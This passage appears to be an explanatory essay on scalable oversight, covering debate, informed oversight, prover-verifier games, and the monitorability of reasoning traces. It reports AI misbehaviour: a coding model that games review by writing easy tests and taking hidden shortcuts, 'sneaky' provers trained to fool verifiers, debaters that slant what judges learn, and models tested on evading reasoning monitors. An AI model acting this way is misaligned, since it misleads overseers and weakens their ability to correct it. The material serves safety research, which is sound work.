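# Must an AI's overseer understand what the AI tells it? Relevance and comprehensibility in scalable oversight

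## What an overseer needs from an AI's information

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) concerns systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The supervisor, or overseer, can be a person or a weaker AI model, and it decides whether an answer or action is good. Developers turn these decisions into the reward signal that trains a model. People later make the same kind of decision when they choose whether to act on what the finished model tells them.

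An overseer can fall behind because the work requires knowledge or skill the overseer lacks, or because there is too much work to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI writes code that no expert could understand. In either case, the overseer comes to rely on information the AI supplies, such as a summary, a list of test results or an argument. Researchers disagree about what that information has to be like and how much of it the overseer has to understand.

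### One adviser or two opponents

In the simplest arrangement, one AI advises a judge, the usual term for an overseer who has to choose between answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) called this consultancy and used it as a baseline. The judge saw a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. A single expert, the consultant, argued for one answer and responded to the judge. Half the time, the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe the reply is in a similar position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, although nobody has told the chatbot to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the forced wrong answers from its version of consultancy to make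 the comparison with debate cleaner.

Debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), adds an opponent. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Training pushes each system to win as often as it can, and since one side's win is the other's loss, neither gains by leaving the other's bad argument unchallenged.

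Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument on which the two sides disagreed, not a full list of considerations about beaches and weather. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues state openly and leave to be tested by experiment.

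Michael and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with human experts who had read a long short story and human judges who saw only the quotations the experts chose to reveal. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 played the expert, judges did about equally well in both. In 52% of the errors in human consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, so the judges did not get what they needed even though they could question the consultant and the software verified that the quotations were genuine.

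### True, relevant, comprehensible

Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." To follow it, the judge must already be able to tell what is useful. It helps to distinguish truth, relevance and comprehensibility. A statement is true if it matches the facts. It is relevant if, once understood, it would change the right decision or how confident one should be in that decision. It is comprehensible to a particular overseer if that overseer has the time and ability to use it correctly.

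Suppose an AI coding agent submits a 6,000-line change to a company's login system, and a reviewer has an hour to accept or reject it. The right decision is to reject it, because the change contains a flaw. Resetting a customer's password doesn't end sessions that are already open, so a thief who is logged in keeps access to the account.

The agent might write, "Resetting a password closes every open session," which is relevant and easy to follow but false. It might write, "All new files follow the team's naming rules," which is true and easy to follow but has no bearing on the decision. Or it might attach a log of 200,000 events in which two entries, far apart, show a session surviving a reset. The log is true and settles the matter, but a reviewer with an hour and no idea what to look for couldn't use it, though a security engineer with a week might understand it fully.

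The sentence "All 1,400 tests pass" is true and slightly relevant to the decision, and the reviewer knows what every word means. But none of the tests resets a password, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude from the sentence that resets must work. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer also needs to know that no test covers resets. In a consultancy the reviewer learns this only by thinking to ask, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to mention it. By the definition above, the sentence was not fully comprehensible to a reviewer who understood its words but drew that false conclusion.

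Truth and relevance can also conflict when a speaker has no wish to deceive. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, define truthfulness in terms of an utterance's effect on the listener's beliefs, and relevance in terms of its effect on the listener's decisions. When the two conflicted in their signalling game, participants traded one off against the other rather than putting either first. An AI that learned from human language or human approval could plausibly learn to do the same.

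Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how far language models slant facts that are all true. Each of their 160 scenarios supplies six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asks for a short summary for the decision-maker. The model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another under instructions that give it an institution's goal, such as raising enrolment. Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly affected which facts appeared, shifting the balance between favourable and adverse facts by at most about 3 percentage points. It had more effect on order and wording. The share of comparisons in which a favourable fact came before an adverse one rose by roughly 4 to 17 percentage points, and the wording leaned towards the goal by a further 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Writing "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900 counts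 as a lean. These scores don't measure the summaries' effect on readers' decisions. Omission probably also matters more in the reviewer's case, because a summary of 6,000 lines of code has to leave out nearly everything, while a summary of six facts has little need to leave any out.

A correct verdict does not rule out slant either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of debate in which the winning side has to report its claims accurately, within a tolerance. Many different reports can still win, and a debater can choose among them to pass on information about something outside the judge's question. The amount passed on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the slant in each round is too small to make the debater lose. This result is about what the transcript contains, and it does not show whether a judge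 takes that information in. But in the login case, a reviewer could rightly reject the change and still come away with an opinion that the debater had selected for them, perhaps about how far to trust the AI next time.

Comprehensibility can be scored separately from whether the needed material is present. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer for legibility, whether a person could follow the text, and for coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A text in an unreadable encoding can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Five models scored above 95% on both when they solved hard exam and puzzle problems. The legibility scores are good, but an AI model did the marking and took nothing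 off for length as such, so a text could score well and still be too long for a reviewer to understand in an hour.

### How much of an argument the overseer has to follow

Suppose next that someone gives the reviewer an argument made up of 900 short claims, each about one function or one case, that together are supposed to show the login change is safe. The word "comprehensible" does not specify how much of this argument the reviewer has to take in.

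One could require the reviewer to follow the whole argument, from the code to the conclusion, and be able to explain it to a colleague. Bodkin and colleagues come close to this position. They think approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and they propose that auditors question the people responsible for the work, who must answer without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. But the team only has to understand the key aspects collectively, and nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

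A weaker requirement is that the reviewer be able to judge any single claim among the 900, and any single inference, without holding all of them in mind. An argument that meets this requirement is locally comprehensible. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three in a row at a time. In theory such a judge is still powerful, because the debaters can steer the dispute to a step the judge can check. But they worry that people who see only a few statements at a time may make more mistakes.

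The weakest demand is that the reviewer understand only the question and the answer. The reviewer knows what it means for the login system to be secure or insecure, but understands none of the reasons for the AI's answer. Confidence in that answer then has to come from elsewhere, such as the AI's record on earlier changes whose safety people established by other means, or knowledge of how its developers trained it. So the overseer still needs relevant and comprehensible information, but about the AI rather than the code.

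This last situation may be common. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that an AI's advantage over people will probably lie less in computation than in facts about the world that it has learned and they have not. A model that has seen millions of code changes may recognise a bad one without having an argument, of any length, that shows why it is bad. *Debate update*, a 2020 post on the limits of debate, similarly argues that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. Supervisors must then either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot the flaws, or trust what models have learned from their training data.

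Irving and colleagues note that even the answer may be too large to read, for instance if it is a 100-page report, so they let the debaters reveal small parts of it as the dispute requires. The login change is an answer of this kind. The reviewer can't fully understand its 6,000 lines but can fully understand the consequence of clicking "accept".

Bowman raises the underlying difficulty in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides from 2023, by asking what happens if the simplest argument for an answer is "just too complex for any judge". A better writer can fix a badly written explanation, and a more patient or more expert judge can get through a long one, but neither helps if the best explanation is too complex for even the best judge. This possibility is awkward for scalable oversight, which the slides describe as an approach that looks to human supervision as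 a source of trust.

One reply is to let the judge decline to decide, as Bowman's outline of debate allows when neither side makes a compelling case. Irving and colleagues regard an honest admission of ignorance as fine but a successful lie as a possible disaster. For the login change, declining to decide means rejection. That is sensible for one change, but a company whose code comes mostly from AI would reject many good changes if a large share of them had no argument short enough to follow.

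### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of how much a message helps an observer with limited abilities. The measure was devised for machine learning and is applied to oversight here only as an illustration, but it makes the difference between relevant and comprehensible information precise.

The measure starts from a prediction game. The observer gives a probability to each possible outcome and pays a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that it gave to the outcome that turns out to be true. An observer who was certain and right pays nothing. One who said fifty-fifty pays 1 bit. One who gave the truth only a 5% chance pays about 4.3 bits. Usable information is the amount by which a message lowers the best average penalty within the observer's reach:

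I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Y is what the observer wants to predict, in this case whether the login change has a security flaw. X is the message, and ∅ means no message. V is the set of prediction rules the observer can carry out. Each rule f in V takes a message x and returns a probability f[x](y) for each outcome y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule in V can reach with the message (strictly, the infimum, which the rules can approach arbitrarily closely). H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average without the message. If V contains every conceivable rule, I_V is ordinary Shannon information, the standard measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

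In this example, a flaw is as likely to be present as absent, so the best average penalty without a message is 1 bit. V is the set of rules that a person can apply by reading. The results for three messages are as follows.

| Message | Shannon information | Best penalty after reading | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a flaw, encrypted | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Whether the files follow the naming rules, in plain words | 0 | 1 bit | 1 − 1 = 0 |
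| Whether there is a flaw, in plain words | 1 bit | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |

The encryption must be public-key, with random padding. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the answer from the encrypted message, but the reviewer could not find it by encrypting "yes" and "no" and comparing the results. The message's usable information is therefore close to zero, though not exactly zero. The reviewer can't use the encrypted message, which is relevant but incomprehensible, or the remark about naming rules, which is comprehensible but irrelevant. The two differ in the Shannon column. Other messages are partly usable. For example, a technical summary that lets the reviewer judge the flaw correctly nine times in ten, with 90% confidence, carries about 0.53 bits of usable information out of the 1 bit available.

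Encryption is the extreme case, and the 200,000-line log is like a milder one that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes. Data can hold much information about an outcome in total, but encode it in such a convoluted form that a simple predictor can use little of it.

Explanation can raise usable information, and this is where the measure departs most from Shannon's. By the data processing inequality, no operation on a message can increase its Shannon information about anything. But if t decrypts X, then I_V(t(X)→Y) is greater than I_V(X→Y), because the reviewer can read the result. An AI that points to the two decisive entries in the log also raises usable information, because it helps the reviewer learn from facts that were already there.

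The 1 bit in the bottom row depends on the message being reliable. If an AI writes "there is no flaw" under every change, sound or not, its message is just as plain but carries 0 bits of either kind. Calculating I_V requires knowing how the message correlates with the truth, and a reviewer who doubts the AI does not know that.

The measure also doesn't capture being misled. Xu and colleagues define it by the best rule in V and require that the observer always be able to ignore the message, so usable information is never negative. Real reviewers can do worse than if they had ignored the message. Suppose "All 1,400 tests pass" accompanies flawed and sound changes equally often. The best rule ignores the sentence, so its usable information is 0. If a reviewer reads it and becomes 95% sure that there is no flaw, their log loss is about 0.07 bits when they are right and 4.3 bits when they are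 wrong. That averages 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit if they had ignored the sentence. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a version of the measure that scores one message at a time can be negative. But a negative score there means that a rule that is best on average failed in a single case, not that the reviewer used a bad rule throughout.

Detecting that requires comparing what judges decide with and without the information. Bowman and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022, with people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than they had unaided, and better than the assistant did alone.

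## The view that the overseer must be able to check the whole argument

If an overseer approves an AI's answer without being able to follow the reasons for it, the approval adds nothing to the AI's own judgement. Suppose one in fifty of the changes the coding agent declares safe is flawed, and the reviewer accepts them all. One in fifty of the accepted changes will then be flawed, the same as if the company had no reviewer. To do better, the reviewer has to catch some of the agent's mistakes. A mistake could be anywhere in the argument, so a reviewer who can check only parts of it may miss the mistake.

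People rely on doctors and pilots whose reasoning they can't follow, but a defender of this view can answer that such trust rests on records that other people were able to check, and that an AI's record may be worth less. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding AI whose developers reward it for the number of its changes that go into use. The AI learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, so it writes tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. A reviewer who went by its excellent record of accepted changes could not tell it from an AI that wrote good code.

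### Informed oversight

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw the principle of informed oversight from cases like this one. They define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. They argue that overseers would rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and were right whenever they endorsed that output.

They use "knew" very broadly, to cover any factor in the AI or its training that shaped the output and that someone could in principle predict from the AI itself. If a model that assesses loan applications marks down people from a minority group, the bias counts as something the model knows. The model may be unable to describe the bias, but researchers might still detect it in the network's internal activity. By contrast, if a chatbot jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at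 a funeral, the cause of the harm lies outside the chatbot.

This requires more than a good explanation. In the login example, the reviewer would want to know whether the agent left out a test of password resets because it had learned that it loses approval when tests fail. A reviewer who knew that would look for other missing tests.

Shah and colleagues admit that informed oversight does not deal with harms the AI itself did not foresee. Their example is an AI that designs a new compound, which turns out to be destructive in a way the AI could not have predicted from what it knew. Overseers who knew everything the AI knew would be just as surprised. Shah and colleagues class these cases as mistakes and leave them to other precautions, such as testing and releasing a system in stages. But checking the argument can sometimes help, because overseers have knowledge of their own. If the agent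 had never considered sessions that were already open, a full account of its reasons would not mention them, but a reviewer who could follow the whole argument might notice the gap.

For practical research, Shah and colleagues narrow the goal to one output at a time and call it amplified oversight. The human's feedback should be as good as it would be if the human understood all the reasons for the output and had unlimited time to reflect. Because the human does not actually have to understand all the reasons, this goal allows methods such as debate, which requires less of the judge. Shah and colleagues also think oversight should take account of reasons that cannot be stated briefly, but they do not know whether informed oversight will work in practice. They use full understanding as the standard for good feedback, without claiming that a human overseer can reach it.

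### Prover-verifier games

Researchers who want to train an AI to give arguments that an overseer can check need a version of that requirement they can measure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, supplied one for school mathematics, building on a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A prover is a model that writes solutions. A verifier is a second model, usually much smaller, that reads a problem and a solution and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. The prover's solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

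- **Completeness:** on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier scores it 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Soundness separates checkable solutions from merely persuasive ones. To train for it, the researchers need attacks on the verifier, so they also train a deceptive, or "sneaky", prover to produce them. Each round of training has two stages.

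1. The researchers train a verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to problems whose answers they know. It earns more the better it separates the two.
2. They hold that verifier fixed and train the provers. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

They then add the new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier on it, so each verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones. The theory requires that a prover always get a higher reward for doing its assigned job than for failing to, and that, among solutions that do the job, more convincing ones get higher rewards. A simple reward with these properties would work as follows.

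| Prover | Final answer | Verifier's score | Prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Helpful | Correct | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | 0.9 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sneaky | Correct | 0.9 | −1 |

In the mathematical version, the verifier commits to a scoring rule first, and the provers then respond with whatever earns them the most reward. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy. If the verifier's rule gave a positive score to some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would submit it, and the verifier would have done better with a different rule. The verifier would also lose reward it could have kept if its rule rejected a correct solution from the helpful prover. A helpful prover that gave an incorrect answer would gain by switching to a correct one. An equilibrium can have none of these faults, so it satisfies both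 completeness and soundness. Kirchner and colleagues also prove the converse, that solutions with both properties form an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the provers can write any solution and that some verifier can classify every solution without error. Since "correct" here refers only to the final answer, such a verifier would in effect already know the answer to every problem and would not need the prover's reasoning. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a verifier weaker than the prover can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues add that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, so experiments had to settle both questions.

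### The 2024 experiment

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family and a large set of grade-school word problems. In the main run, the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. A single model served as both provers, with different instructions for each role.

The reward that worked best broke one of the theory's rules, because it gave −1 to any solution that scored below the average for its batch, whatever the answer. A reward closer to the one in the table did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it led the two provers to settle quickly into different styles, so the verifier could identify the writer without checking any mathematics.

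For comparison, they trained another prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

They then gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness, but faster and more accurate from round to round at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

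People also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to catch in later rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small model can also fool a hurried person. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

The verifier's size made a large difference. Training went much the same way for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, later rounds didn't make the verifier any harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may explain some of this, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, the method could fail when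 overseers need it most, once the AI is far more capable than they are.

The people in this experiment could presumably have solved grade-school problems themselves, given more time. The results are good evidence that training can make a solution quicker to check, but little evidence about whether it could make an argument checkable for someone who lacks the knowledge to follow it. The method also needs problems with known answers, since both provers' rewards depend on them. Nobody has an answer key for the login change, so a prover trained this way would have to apply what it learned from problems that do have one.

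### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%.

Whether checkability is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, generously, that the overseer can check the 60% model's solutions perfectly and the 80% model's solutions not at all. On 100 problems, the overseer would accept 60 correct answers and no incorrect ones from the checkable model. Accepting everything from the other model would bring 80 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones. That is 20 more of each, so the checkable model is the better choice whenever an incorrect answer does more harm than a correct one does good,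 as it usually would in a login system.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate the tax, because the model had to use the same text both to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning, since they feared such pressure might lead a model to hide its intentions.

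Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver for correctness alone and then leaving it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and it gets more reward if the verifier finds the rewritten solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and it is rewarded for arguing convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to separate correct from incorrect answers in both kinds of text. Kim and Lee also drop the requirement that a checkable prover always be right. The verifier must accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones, but the solver can still fail on hard problems.

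They used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues, and tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, but the design comes close to guaranteeing this, because Kim and Lee give the translator the solver's final answer and instruct it to end with that answer. It would be more impressive if the rewritten solutions were also easier to check, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They report that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

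The 22.3% also comes from a weak comparison. Kim and Lee changed several parts of the original method and stopped their reproduction after four rounds. They acknowledge that the prover in the ordinary game had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of the loss.

### Whether a rewritten solution gives the real reasons

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's work, and 99.8% of translations did. They also instruct the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

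In one of their sample problems, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver works out that the library lent 126 books on the second day, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator writes down 42 and 126 and then gives the answer 168. The sneaky translator writes down the same two numbers and gives the answer 126. The two solutions differ in little except the last line, and the faithful translator leaves out the addition, which a reader would need to choose between them. This is only one example, and most readers can do the addition themselves. But a reviewer checking an argument about 6,000 lines of code might not be able to fill in a missing step, or notice that it was missing.

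A translator can safely replace the solver's reasons with different ones if the new argument is complete and valid, because a proof establishes its conclusion however the solver arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone check a solution, from explaining how the model reasoned. If a rewritten argument covered every way of logging in and out, the reviewer could accept the login change without knowing why the agent thought it was safe.

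But most decisions don't allow a proof. Suppose an AI recommends a supplier because of a bias it picked up in training, and a translator justifies the choice by price and delivery times. The overseer could confirm every statement about price and delivery and still not learn why the AI preferred that supplier. Shah and colleagues warn that explanations AIs generate directly may be convincing but in bad faith, and the translator's reward does not rule this out. As Kim and Lee define the game, the faithful translator even gains by making the solver's wrong answers convincing, although the reward they used in training is negative in those cases. One could test a translator by changing the solver's reasoning but not its answer, and seeing whether the translation changed too. Kim and Lee do not report such a test.

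### Reading the model's own reasoning

An overseer could instead read the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working out an answer. This comes closer to informed oversight because the model uses the text to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues found high scores for legibility and coverage, which is encouraging. But they graded only traces that led to correct answers, whereas overseers most need to follow the traces that lead to wrong ones. Under their rubric, a trace can also count as legible even if it is confused or tells the reader little about the final answer.

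In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker reader could use a trace. They gave a small model progressively longer opening portions of a stronger model's trace and recorded how often the small model could then reach the correct answer. They used 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

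More accurate models tended to write less useful traces. The correlation was −0.39, and barely changed when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh out of twelve for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate models, had the most useful traces, and DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, came third. So a capable model can write a trace that weaker readers can use, but training for accuracy doesn't reliably produce one.

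Short traces were not the most useful either. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 and ranked second. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a whole argument, because a short trace may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs, and a long one may take more time than the reader has.

Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that their measure predicts how well weak models can verify traces in mathematics and logic, though less so where the reasoning depends on facts. Their readers were small models rather than people. They also left out proprietary models such as GPT-5, whose developers give outsiders only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore read a rewritten version, which may omit or replace the real reasons, as a translator's version might.

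Developers can read the full traces of their own models, but these may become less informative too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reported a decrease in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes as it reasons, relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI said that it took the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

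Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra worried several safety experts. A looped Transformer runs data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it produces any text. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until AI models' reasoning steps became completely opaque to people, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

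If models did stop writing their reasons down, an overseer who wanted the whole argument would have to recover it from inside the network. Shah and colleagues hope interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, will eventually let researchers test whether an AI's explanation matches its internal reasoning. In 2025 they judged the field still too young for this.

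## The view that each step must be understandable but the whole need not be

Irving and colleagues designed debate for arguments too large for any judge to read. The judge has to understand only the one step on which the debaters end up disagreeing. Because the dispute could end at any step, each step has to be understandable on its own.

### How a dispute narrows

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change, similar to the one in the login example. One AI writes the change and another reviews it. Their dispute might go as follows.

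1. The reviewing AI claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding AI traces what the function does with that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewing AI disputes a single step of the trace, where the function calls a library, a package of ready-made code. It claims that the library doesn't behave as the coding AI says.
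4. The coding AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewing AI replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one to dispute, and split that one again until they reach something the judge can settle directly. For example, if a dispute about a change to a live system comes down to which version the system is running, a person can quickly look that up and reward whichever AI was right, without reading the rest of the change.

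If the reviewing AI is right about the library version, the judge has found a fault in the coding AI's defence. If it is wrong, the failed objection counts in favour of the thousands of other lines too, because the reviewing AI could have attacked anything in the change and had every reason to choose its best objection. If the judge had instead picked the library version to check at random, the result would reveal almost nothing about the rest.

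Irving and colleagues compare debate between two AIs to Go. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and a novice can count the score at the end. The comparison holds only if the reviewing AI is good at finding flaws. It fails for obfuscated arguments, where both AIs know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

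### Twenty rounds for a million steps

A dispute can narrow very fast. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for long calculations, such as a simulation in which each state follows from the one before. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the result halfway through that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. For a calculation of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the dispute shrinks like this:

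| Rounds completed | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

A judge who spent a minute on each step would need about two years, working nonstop, to check them all. In general, T steps take log₂ T rounds, so a billion steps would take 30.

The procedure works only if the judge can read the halfway results and Bob knows which half contains the error. It also suits calculations better than typical arguments, which may have no natural halfway point. The debaters could use it on the 900 claims about the login change only if those claims fell into groups, each with an intermediate conclusion that they could dispute.

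### PSPACE, NEXP and unlimited debaters

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to study how far debate could extend a weak judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

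Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI supplies a proof, H can also answer those in NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that H can check. A second AI can then object to what the first one says. If Alice makes one statement, x, about a question q, and Bob makes one reply, y, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that H will accept whatever Bob replies. More turns add more layers of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although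 nobody has proved it. If they are right, an opponent lets the judge settle questions that a single adviser's proof could not.

PSPACE is the limit because the judge must be able to read the intermediate results. If one of them is longer than the whole debate, Alice can describe it only vaguely. She can then interpret her description differently depending on which half of the calculation Bob attacks.

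In *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed cross-examination to prevent this. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know which half he went on to attack. Alice must therefore settle the details in advance or risk contradicting herself. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. *Debate update* explains the resulting hope that if an argument existed in which a person could understand each step, debate could reward the right answer even if no person could ever get through the whole argument.

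Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find an error if there is one. The researchers never expected to have such debaters, but they hoped an AI would learn compact representations of a problem that would guide it to the right part of an argument too large to write out. By the end of 2020, they thought this hope had been too optimistic. Irving and colleagues had called the complexity results only analogies from the start.

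### The factored cognition hypothesis

The theorems apply only where an argument with checkable steps exists. The factored cognition hypothesis is that such arguments exist for much of what people will want to ask an AI. *Debate update* considers it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has some supporting argument, perhaps a very long one, in which a person could understand every step. Under the hypothesis, a vast hierarchy of people could reach the AI's answer even if none of them understood the whole argument. Each person would answer a small question using answers from the people below.

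The argument doesn't have to match the AI's own reasoning, so this view requires less than informed oversight does. Debate might establish that a supplier is the best choice without revealing that the AI favoured it because of a bias.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, gives a general reason to think that checkable arguments exist. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a simple theoretical computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, so rewriting the AI's reasoning in steps that people can judge should make it at most polynomially longer. The post concedes that the result could still be far too long. For example, if the number of steps is cubed, 1,000 steps become a billion.

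The steps must also be relevant to whether the answer is true. A person with a calculator could check any single multiplication inside a neural network, but checking them all would show only that the network produced its answer, not that the answer is right. If a useful step depends on a concept the judge lacks, the debaters have to explain the concept or split the step further, and both make the argument longer.

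### The physics experiments

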